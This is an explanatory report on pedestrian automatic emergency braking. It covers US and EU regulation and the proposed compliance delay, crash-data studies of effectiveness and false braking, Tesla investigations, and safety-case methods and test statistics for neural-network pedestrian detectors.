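| Pedestrian tests in the dark | None | Low and high beams, no street lighting |
| Repeat after a failed run | Once | None |
| Evidence on false braking | Manufacturer's explanation and data | Two track tests |

FMVSS No. 127 demands far more of a camera at night than Regulation No. 152, which has no night test. It is also stricter than Euro NCAP's night crossing tests, which are lit by street lamps and give partial marks for slowing down. But Regulation No. 152, the European rule, protects more people for now because it is the only one of the two regulations that carmakers have to meet.

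The legal procedures also differ. In the EU, an approval authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA later buys some and tests them. If a car fails, the manufacturer may have to recall every car of that model it has sold. A rule that doesn't allow repeat test runs is therefore riskier for a carmaker in the US than in the EU, where a failure would usually be found before the car went on sale.

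### The carmakers' petition and lawsuit

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group for carmakers in the US, petitioned NHTSA to change the standard. Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker filed their own petitions. NHTSA lists their main requests:

- permit contact with the dummy or the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 10 km/h
- let a car pass if it succeeds in several runs out of a larger number, for example five out of seven
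- lower the highest test speeds
- permit a switch to turn the system off.

The Alliance argued that NHTSA had not shown that the whole fleet could comply. No car in the agency's 2020 research met all the requirements. In its tests of 2023 models, only one car avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and the Alliance said that car failed at least one run of the hardest test.

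NHTSA replied that this car had passed although its maker had not designed it for the standard, and that it cost less than the average new car. It also cited IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of models that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024. The law allows the agency to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, so NHTSA did not need to show that existing cars met every requirement.

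This evidence is weaker for pedestrians than for vehicles. The IIHS result is for a car-sized target, which is much easier for a camera or radar to detect than a person in dark clothes. The Toyota Camry and Subaru Forester did very well in the night tests by AAA and IIHS, but only at 40 km/h. A car needs about twice the distance to stop at 60 km/h, so the results do not show that even these two models would pass at that speed.

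#### Consistency and repeat runs

The Alliance also pointed to variation between runs. In NHTSA's research with three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a delay of that size can turn a stop into an impact at about 20 km/h. To pass every time, a system must brake early enough to allow for this variation.

NHTSA answered that manufacturers control the variation between their own cars and that every car they sell has to meet the minimum. It refused to allow repeat runs or low-speed contact.

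Allowing repeat runs would have weakened the standard considerably. A car that hit the dummy in one run out of ten would pass a test requiring five successes in seven runs 97% of the time. But a very reliable car can fail under the strict rule. The scenario table has 12 combinations of scenario and lighting. If NHTSA tested each at five speeds, a car that succeeded in 99% of runs would have only a 55% chance of completing all 60 without contact. In practice, the agency usually runs fewer tests, and failures tend to cluster in the hardest conditions. A manufacturer still has to plan for a success rate well above 99%, and no published night test has enough runs to demonstrate such a rate.

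#### Early braking and false alarms

The carmakers' most serious safety argument is that the standard could cause crashes. In 2024 the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, told Congress that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect, and that other vehicles would hit them from behind.

This argument is partly right, because a car that must avoid all contact has to brake before the pedestrian enters its path, so it will sometimes brake for people who then stop at the kerb. In the dark, carmakers may also have to lower the confidence threshold to find the dummy in time, which would cause more false alarms.

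This does not show how many false alarms the standard would cause. Better detectors and predictions can reduce both misses and false alarms, and a car can brake gently at first and harder once the danger is clearer. The standard's net effect depends on how often such systems brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, which a track test cannot measure.

Sidley, a law firm, describes NHTSA's response to the petitions as largely a denial. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to overturn the standard. The court has since suspended the case without ruling on it. Soon after the administration changed in January 2025, NHTSA postponed the November 2024 amendments by almost two months, to 20 March 2025, but left the 2029 compliance date unchanged.

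### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The deadline for most manufacturers would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that complete or modify vehicles would have until 1 September 2032.

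The agency's reason is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", although the agency had called it mature enough to require in 2024.

The tests were part of the New Car Assessment Program, the government's consumer ratings for new cars. NHTSA decided in 2024 to add pedestrian braking to the program from model year 2026, but later postponed this to model year 2027 (NHTSA, 2025). The November announcement does not list the cars, the test speeds or the number of failures, and it does not separate results for pedestrians from those for vehicles ahead. The problems in low light probably involve pedestrians, because all the tests in the dark in FMVSS No. 127 use a pedestrian dummy. Vehicles ahead may account for most of the problems at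 high speed, since the tests for them go up to 100 km/h.

Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how far the cars are from passing. Carmakers might solve the problem by 2029 with better headlights and software if most models fail only on low beams above 50 km/h. They have much more work to do if many cars still fail to react to a pedestrian at 40 km/h, as two of the four in AAA's 2025 tests sometimes did.

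#### The case against delay

Cathy Chase called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She is president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety groups and insurers. She pointed out that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply, and that the government was speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

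Chase also cited NHTSA's figure that 90% of new cars have some form of emergency braking. That figure is little evidence of whether they could pass, because a system can satisfy the voluntary commitment without detecting pedestrians.

The estimated loss of life is a stronger argument. By NHTSA's own 2024 estimate, two years of the standard would save 724 lives, 476 of them pedestrians. Waiting would lose fewer lives than that if carmakers kept improving their systems in the meantime, as they did without a legal requirement between AAA's night tests of 2019 and 2025. But a deadline also applies to the carmakers that would otherwise improve their models last.

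The delay would also cover the daylight tests, although NHTSA's reason for it concerns high speeds and low light. The agency's 2023 proposal had a phased schedule, with lower speeds for some of the night pedestrian tests in the first year. A similar schedule now could keep the 2029 date for the tests that many cars can already pass and allow more time for the rest. It would not satisfy carmakers who also object to the no-contact rule by day, but it would match the delay more closely to the problem NHTSA describes.

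#### What is still undecided

The 2031 date is a proposal. NHTSA is accepting comments for 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*. It has asked for data on whether carmakers can meet the standard, how often systems brake when there is no hazard, and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The proposal would also clarify how far a car's speed may vary during a test and add a procedure to check that the system detects its own malfunctions.

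Sidley wrote that the planned proposal would also make the performance tests easier. The November announcement does not describe lower pedestrian test speeds or an end to the no-contact rule, but its questions could lead to later changes. Chase urged NHTSA not to weaken the requirements. September 2029 remains the legal deadline unless the agency adopts the change in a final rule.

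## What crash records show

Police and insurance records indicate that cars with pedestrian AEB hit fewer pedestrians than similar cars without it. Most estimates put the reduction between 8% and 35%. A study of cars from model years 2017 to 2020 found no benefit on unlit roads at night, and later research has not shown that newer cars do better there. Thousands of owners have complained about unnecessary braking, but they have reported few crashes for the number of cars involved.

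### Two ways to compare cars

One method compares pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year for cars with and without the system. An insured vehicle year is one car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each. Researchers choose models on which the system was optional and adjust for differences such as the drivers' ages. Insurance records do not show how much of the driving took place in the dark or on fast roads, so this method cannot give a crash rate for those conditions.

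Quasi-induced exposure avoids this problem by using a second type of crash to measure how much cars are on the road. The second type must be one that the system cannot affect. Researchers usually choose crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The following numbers are invented:

| | Pedestrian crashes | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the system | 60 | 4,000 | 0.015 |
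| Cars without it | 100 | 5,000 | 0.020 |

The raw counts suggest 40% fewer pedestrian crashes, but the cars with the system were also on the road less, since other vehicles hit them less often. Dividing the two ratios corrects for this:

odds ratio = (60/4,000) / (100/5,000) = 0.75

The system therefore appears to reduce pedestrian crashes by 25%. The standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm is √(1/60 + 1/100 + 1/4,000 + 1/5,000), or 0.165, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.04. This interval includes 1, so 160 pedestrian crashes are too few to rule out that the system has no effect. The thousands of rear-end crashes do little to narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest counts.

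To study the system's effect in the dark, researchers compare pedestrian crashes in the dark with rear-end crashes in the dark. The method fails if the system changes how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. If unnecessary braking causes some of those crashes, the system looks more effective than it is. For instance, if it had caused 200 of the 4,000 rear-end crashes in the example, the correct count would be 3,800 and the true reduction 21%.

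### Cicchino's study

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used both methods. It compared versions of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB, covering 12 makes and model years 2017 to 2020. Police records from 18 states contained 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars, 266 of which killed or seriously injured a pedestrian.

Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. The difference shrank to 27% after Cicchino adjusted for vehicle model, driver age and sex, state, year and headlight quality. Quasi-induced exposure gave a difference of 25%, based on the 646 pedestrian crashes with detailed enough records. The table shows the change in pedestrian crashes. All results except those in the first row come from quasi-induced exposure.

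| Conditions | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, per insured vehicle year | −27% | −38% to −14% |
| All, quasi-induced exposure | −25% | −41% to −5% |
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | −34% | −54% to −5% |
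| Speed limit 40–45 mph (64–72 km/h) | −22% | −45% to +19% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

Only about 70 of the 646 crashes happened on unlit roads in the dark, and the interval around the 32% increase there runs from a useful reduction to more than a doubling. The increase therefore does not mean that the system causes crashes on those roads. However, the result for unlit roads differed significantly from those for daylight and lit roads. The difference between turning and not turning was also significant. The evidence on speed is weaker, because the result for the fastest roads did not differ significantly from those for slower ones.

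When Cicchino excluded crashes that happened in unlit darkness, on roads with a limit of at least 50 mph or while the car was turning, the reduction rose to 49% by insured vehicle year and 45% by quasi-induced exposure. She notes that 48% of pedestrian deaths in 2019 happened in unlit darkness or on roads with those limits, so the system did best in conditions that account for only about half of the deaths.

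The system's effect on crashes that kill or seriously injure a pedestrian is uncertain. These crashes were 21% less frequent by the first method and 3% less frequent by the second, but neither result was statistically significant. Pedestrian crashes involving cars with the system were no less likely to be serious than those involving cars without it. Braking too late to prevent a crash should still make some impacts slower, but the sample was too small to show whether it did.

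Hondas and Subarus account for more than two-thirds of all the pedestrian crashes in the study, and for 83% of those involving cars with the system. The results may therefore provide little evidence about the other ten makes.

### Other estimates

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, has no direct count of pedestrian crashes, so it counts insurance claims for injury to another person with no accompanying claim for vehicle damage. These claims were 35% less frequent for Subarus with pedestrian AEB than for the same models without it. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) cites this result and smaller studies of General Motors and Toyota cars in asking NHTSA to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions.

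Volvo's system had a similar effect in Sweden, where insurers received 21% fewer claims for collisions with pedestrians, but the number of crashes was small. In Japan, Subaru reported in 2016 that its cars with automatic braking had about half as many injury crashes with pedestrians per 10,000 vehicles as those without. Subaru compared raw rates, so differences between drivers or models could explain part of the gap.

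The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which US carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched records of 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, model years 2015 to 2023, with police reports from 16 states. It used quasi-induced exposure, as Cicchino's analysis did, but had more than 25 times as many relevant crashes (17,220).

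| Cars and data | Reduction | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru, US insurance claims | 35% | Statistically significant |
| Volvo, Swedish insurance claims | 21% | Wide confidence interval |
| Toyota, US crashes | 16% | Not significant |
| General Motors, US crashes | 14% | Not significant |
| Twelve makes, US crashes (Cicchino) | 25–27% | Significant |
| Nine carmakers, US injury crashes (PARTS) | 8.5% | Significant, 3.6% to 13.2% |

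PARTS found a 10.0% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with an interval of 1.5% to 17.8%. This is better evidence than Cicchino's that the system prevents serious crashes, although the effect is modest. In the same study, emergency braking for vehicles ahead cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%.

About 82,000 pedestrians were killed or injured in US crashes in 2019. Cicchino calculated that pedestrian AEB on every vehicle could have prevented more than 23,000 of these casualties. Using the PARTS estimate instead, the figure would be about 7,000.

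### Why the estimates differ

Chance may explain part of the gap. For injury crashes, Cicchino's interval from quasi-induced exposure (9% to 45%) overlaps with the PARTS interval, though her interval from insured vehicle years (17% to 40%) does not.

The studies also differed in which cars they compared. Cicchino compared versions of the same model, while PARTS compared cars with pedestrian AEB to all others in its data and adjusted for size class and model year instead of the exact model. Almost all recent cars have emergency braking, so there are few new cars without it to compare. PARTS therefore subtracted an estimate of how much safer newer cars are for other reasons. If that estimate was too high, the study understates the benefit.

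PARTS also counted collisions with cyclists and with people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. Its data go back to model year 2015, so they include older systems than Cicchino's do. The benefit was larger for cars from 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Drivers who pay for a safety option may be more careful than those who do not, and adjusting for age and sex does not remove this difference. If careful drivers hit fewer pedestrians but are hit from behind just as often, the quasi-induced exposure estimate of the system's effect will include the effect of their care. Making the system standard eliminates this error but leaves no comparison group.

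Finally, many minor collisions never reach the police. More than 90% of the pedestrian collisions in the PARTS data involved an injury, probably because people seldom report collisions that injure no one. If a car brakes late and only nudges someone, the collision may leave no record, in which case the study counts it as prevented. Police officers rather than doctors judge the severity of the injuries in these records, which adds error to the results for serious crashes.

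### Darkness and newer systems

None of these studies shows that newer systems prevent crashes on unlit roads. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), which presents Cicchino's results, notes that the cars that performed best in night track tests were too new to be in her data.

PARTS tested whether the benefit varied with light, speed limit or weather and found no significant variation. This does not contradict Cicchino's result, because PARTS used a strict statistical criterion that can miss real differences and published no separate estimate for darkness. It probably has enough data to calculate a useful one. If 11% of its crashes happened on unlit roads in the dark, as in Cicchino's data, it would have nearly 1,900 such crashes, enough to estimate the effect to within roughly 15 percentage points.

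Crash records also lag several years behind the technology. The PARTS data end in 2023, so they include none of the 2024 and 2025 models that AAA tested, some of which braked reliably for a dummy in the dark. Soon hardly any new cars will lack the system, leaving researchers few to use for comparison. They could instead compare models that did well in IIHS's 2022 and 2023 night ratings with models that did badly.

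### Detector, brakes, headlights and driver

Police reports record that a car hit someone, but not whether the detector found the person, whether a warning sounded, or whether the driver or the system braked first. Crash statistics also don't distinguish between a driver who looks up and stops in time because of a warning and a car that stops automatically. PARTS knew only that the factory had installed the system, not whether it was on.

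The effects of the headlights and the detector are especially hard to separate at night, because headlights help both the camera and the driver. Cicchino adjusted for IIHS's headlight ratings, but her estimates of the headlights' effect were very uncertain. Cars with headlights rated good had 26% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars with headlights rated poor, with an interval from 57% fewer to 28% more.

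These studies also cannot show how well cameras work on their own. PARTS did not distinguish camera-only systems from those that also had radar. A weak result in the dark could be due to the detector, a cautious braking rule, or speeds too high for braking to help. Telling these causes apart would require recordings from the cars, like those investigators used to reconstruct the Tempe crash.

### Unnecessary braking

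US investigations give some idea of how often owners complain that emergency braking activated without cause. The table combines the complaint counts with the number of vehicles involved. The last two columns include reports to manufacturers as well as to NHTSA, where the agency gives them.

| Cars | Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA per 100,000 vehicles | All reports per 100,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
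|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | Nearly 3 million | About 43 | – | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 36 | 161 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–2019 | 156,376 | 44 | 169 | 2 |

The complaint rates are similar, but they are a poor measure of how often the cars brake without cause. They cover several years of driving rather than a fixed distance, many drivers never complain, and publicity encourages complaints. When NHTSA began investigating the CR-V and Accord in 2022, it had 278 complaints about 1,732,000 cars, or 16 per 100,000, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (2022).

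Honda and Volkswagen both suggested that some customers had misunderstood the systems' limits. But many Honda owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the false braking or called it normal. NHTSA found that the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas had a higher rate of reports than comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 Atlas did not. This suggests a fault in particular cars rather than a level of false braking common to all such systems. The agency upgraded its Volkswagen investigation in December 2024.

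In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. NHTSA has also opened an engineering analysis of about 250,000 Daimler heavy trucks that may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025).

#### Crashes caused by false braking

The 47 alleged crashes in the CR-V and Accord amount to about 1.6 per 100,000 cars over several years. The agency also counted 93 incidents with injuries. These totals cover braking for any obstacle and do not separate rear-end collisions from other crashes.

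By comparison, a 27% reduction from Cicchino's rate of 41.6 means about 11 fewer pedestrian crashes per 100,000 cars a year. The 8.5% reduction from PARTS would mean about 3.5 fewer. The benefit therefore appears larger than the harm, even before counting the collisions with other vehicles that emergency braking prevents. But if owners reported only one crash in ten, the true number would be about 16 per 100,000 cars, and the margin would be much smaller when counting only pedestrian crashes.

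Cicchino's two methods offer a rough check on whether false braking caused many rear-end collisions. If it had, the benefit estimated from quasi-induced exposure should have been larger than the one based on insured vehicle years. It was slightly smaller, at 25% compared with 27%. The two analyses used different sets of crashes, so this rules out only a large effect. A more direct test would compare how often cars with and without the system are hit from behind per insured vehicle year.

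#### Tesla's "phantom braking"

A much larger set of complaints concerns Tesla's cruise control and driver assistance. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) found reports of sudden slowing for 25,900 of 695,000 cars, or 3.7%. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring action, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

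The agency treated this braking as separate from emergency braking because it happened only while the driver was using the assistance features. It is still relevant to cameras because some of Tesla's data matched the company's move in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reports became rare after Tesla changed its software, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

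### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The investigation followed four crashes in poor visibility, including one in November 2023 in which a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

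Unlike emergency braking, FSD controls the car continuously. The investigation is examining whether FSD detects when glare, dust or something similar has degraded its view, and whether it warns the driver early enough to take over. It does not measure how well Tesla's emergency braking detects pedestrians, although sun glare that blinds a camera would affect both systems.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise the poor visibility or warned only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved visibility check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, and estimated that the change might have affected three of the nine crashes.

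These numbers do not give a crash rate, because the agency has not published how far cars drove with FSD in such conditions. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting. The numbers do not show that radar would have prevented the crashes, but the agency is looking into Tesla's decision to stop using it. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the agency has asked Tesla for an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

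On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is examining six more crashes that may be related. NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information on 2 July. Most answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them.

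## Arguing that a learned detector is safe enough

A carmaker has to decide whether its detector is safe enough before it starts selling the braking system, years before crash records are available. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines as "a comprehensive, defensible, and valid justification of the safety of a system". A safety case applies to a given use in a defined environment, so one written for dry country roads does not cover a city at night.

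A safety case applies to a given use in a defined environment, so a case for dry country roads does not cover a city at night.

Carmakers seldom publish their safety cases, but a complete one is public for SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released its code, images and the full safety argument for its detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

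### Why conventional software checks are not enough

Engineers can check conventional software against a specification. If a car should brake whenever stopping would require a deceleration of more than 6 m/s², a reviewer can find that rule in the code, and a tester can try values on either side of the threshold. Nobody can write such a rule for "pedestrian", because it would have to cover a child in a costume, a man carrying a ladder and a woman half hidden by a van.

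Developers of a learned detector supply labelled examples, and training uses them to set the network's weights. SMIRK uses a small version of YOLO with about 7.5 million weights, and a reviewer cannot trace a missed person to a mistake in any one of them. The car can fail to detect someone even when the program that runs the network has no bugs and the chip works perfectly. Engineers also learn less from testing a network than from testing ordinary code, because a network that detects a person in one image may miss the same person after a small change in the light.

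### Three ISO standards

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. For software, the standard relies on methods such as code analysis instead of a maximum failure rate. These methods can find bugs in the program that runs a network, but not gaps in what the network has learned.

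ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing is broken. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from the standard in which a system ignores a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. Developers list the situations in which the system could cause harm, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to set the numerical criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

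ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies to AI in production road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It covers safety requirements, metrics and thresholds, system design and data, including whether the data contain people of different sizes, ages and poses. It deals with machine learning in general and does not cover the details of deep networks. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

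None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. The developer has to choose one and defend it.

### SMIRK

Borg and colleagues deliberately chose easy operating conditions:

- a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields
- a car speed of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, upright, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h
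- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and clean sensors.

These conditions exclude darkness, crowds, parked cars and people who stop at the kerb. The simulated pedestrian never changes speed or direction, so a simple prediction of their path is always right. SMIRK can therefore brake at full force as soon as the time to collision falls below four seconds, when a car at 70 km/h is still 78 m away. A real car that did this would stop for many people who were not going to step in front of it.

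The system works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is below four seconds, the YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. A monitor checks whether the content of the network's box resembles the training images.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in the air.
5. The car brakes.

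The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Its error is the average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)². Because the autoencoder learned only from the training images, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and SMIRK permanently rejects any object with an error above 0.004. The monitor is off within 10 m because the errors there were too unreliable to use.

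Borg and colleagues added the monitor because they concluded from their hazard analysis that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract an unexpected full stop.

#### Requirements and results

The images show eight simulated people and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, which the system should ignore. The developers trained the network on three of the people and one shape. Engineers from a different company then tested it on a businesswoman, a child, a road worker and two shapes, none of which had appeared in the training images.

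| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues give the last limit as 1% in their requirements and 3% in their results. The first row understates the detector's performance because they divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian, the network alone found 99.9% of pedestrians, and the network with the monitor found 98.0%. The system also met its other two requirements, with position errors of at most 13 cm (the limit was 50 cm) and a speed of more than 10 images a second.

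The monitor rejected every plain shape, which brought the false positives below the limit. But it also increased the misses within 50 m from 165 to about 2,930, and over 90% of the additional misses were of the road worker. It added few misses for the businesswoman and the child, who were equally new to it. This kind of monitor measures only how unusual something looks, so it can reject unusual people as well as unusual objects.

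The team then tested the whole SMIRK system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations of settings so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 m away ran toward the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and normal hard braking, the car should have slowed by about 26 km/h, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why it slowed so little. In 13 scenarios with plain shapes instead of a pedestrian, SMIRK never braked.

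#### The structure of the argument

The safety case follows a method from the University of York called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. Borg and colleagues drew the argument in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The main claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements under the stated conditions. The claims below it are that

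- the requirements are right, because reviewers from the partner organisations inspected them
- the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate
- the developers chose and trained the network appropriately
- the network meets the requirements in independent tests
- the whole system still meets them in operation, with the monitor handling unfamiliar inputs.

#### Limits that the developers acknowledge

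Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they did not systematically study how the safety argument would transfer to one. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so they include hardly any of the posts, bushes and signs that cause false alarms on real streets. Every simulated pedestrian also had the same radar signature. Gu and colleagues considered the original images too unrepresentative of city crossings and later extended them to include groups of up to three people on each side of the road.

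An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not tell plain shapes from people. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, so it is less suited to detecting that the car has left its operating conditions.

### KI Absicherung

German carmakers and suppliers worked on the same problem from 2019 to 2022 in the KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") project. It had 24 partners, including Volkswagen, BMW and Bosch, and a budget of €41 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The test case was pedestrian detection in single frames from a camera or laser scanner, according to Schwalbe's *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023).

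Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, outline the work. One group built detectors, and another generated synthetic street scenes to train and test them. A third developed ways to find and reduce errors, and a fourth tried to combine the results into a safety argument for urban intersections. The partners collected four kinds of evidence:

- measured error rates
- tests for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise or rain
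- evidence that measures during development had worked, such as better coverage of the training data
- evidence that monitors in the car would catch remaining errors.

The supplier Valeo contributed argument diagrams on robustness and on whether a dataset is representative. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022) describes the aim as turning a "black box" into an ever lighter "grey box", whose behaviour engineers can observe and influence.

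The project's main result was an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument, and the partners planned to bring that consensus to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee. The project did not prove any detector safe, and according to Gimm and Schicktanz, the group responsible for the argument did not claim it could produce a complete proof for a particular pedestrian detector. The group assumed from the start that an AI function would be hard to justify without additional safety measures.

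Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* reports that current networks fall short of usual safety expectations, such as finding over 99% of pedestrians, and that a single average score hides their weak points. Feifel and colleagues separated nearby pedestrians from distant ones for a similar reason. Fraunhofer suggests restricting the safety claim, for example to people between 3 and 50 m away who are less than half hidden. The narrower claim would be easier to support, but it would leave out a child emerging from behind a parked car, and its 50 m limit is shorter than the 54 m at which a car travelling at 100 km/h has to react.

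Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a later German project that is again using pedestrian detection as its example, in three use cases of increasing complexity.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

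(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is good for about 30 trials or more, and the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five runs without a failure cannot rule out that a car fails almost half the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. At ten minutes a run, 3,000 runs would take 500 hours for a single combination of speed, lighting and dummy. Legal tests, with two runs per combination, cannot establish such a rate. Strictly, a carmaker that retrains its network would have to repeat all the runs, because the new version may fail in different situations.

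The same bound applies to false alarms per mile. To show that a car makes fewer than one false emergency stop per 100,000 miles, a carmaker needs 300,000 miles of representative driving without a false stop.

#### Why images do not count as separate trials

SMIRK's independent test used 208,884 images, but they came from only 1,888 simulated sequences of about 110 images each. Because misses tend to come in runs, the images within a sequence are not separate trials. A standard correction estimates how many independent images would carry the same information:

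effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of images per sequence, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same sequence. The test is equivalent to about 3,800 independent images if the correlation is 0.5, and to one independent image per sequence if it is 1.

The test included only three people, so it provides very little evidence of how often the detector would fail on people who look different. If each person counted as one trial and the detector had passed all three, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 63%.

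The results for the road worker show how misleading a rate per image can be. With the monitor, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of images, about 2,550 more images than without it. These additional misses could fill about two dozen of his 616 sequences or be scattered across all of them. Since SMIRK never reverses a rejection, a single rejected image could prevent it from braking for him. He appeared in four of the 25 braking scenarios, and the car braked each time, but four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

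### Simulated pedestrians as evidence

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials and to test situations that would be dangerous on a road. More trials reduce random error, but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real world. If a detector misses 1% of simulated people and 5% of real ones, a million simulated runs will produce an estimate very close to 1%, which is a fifth of the real miss rate.

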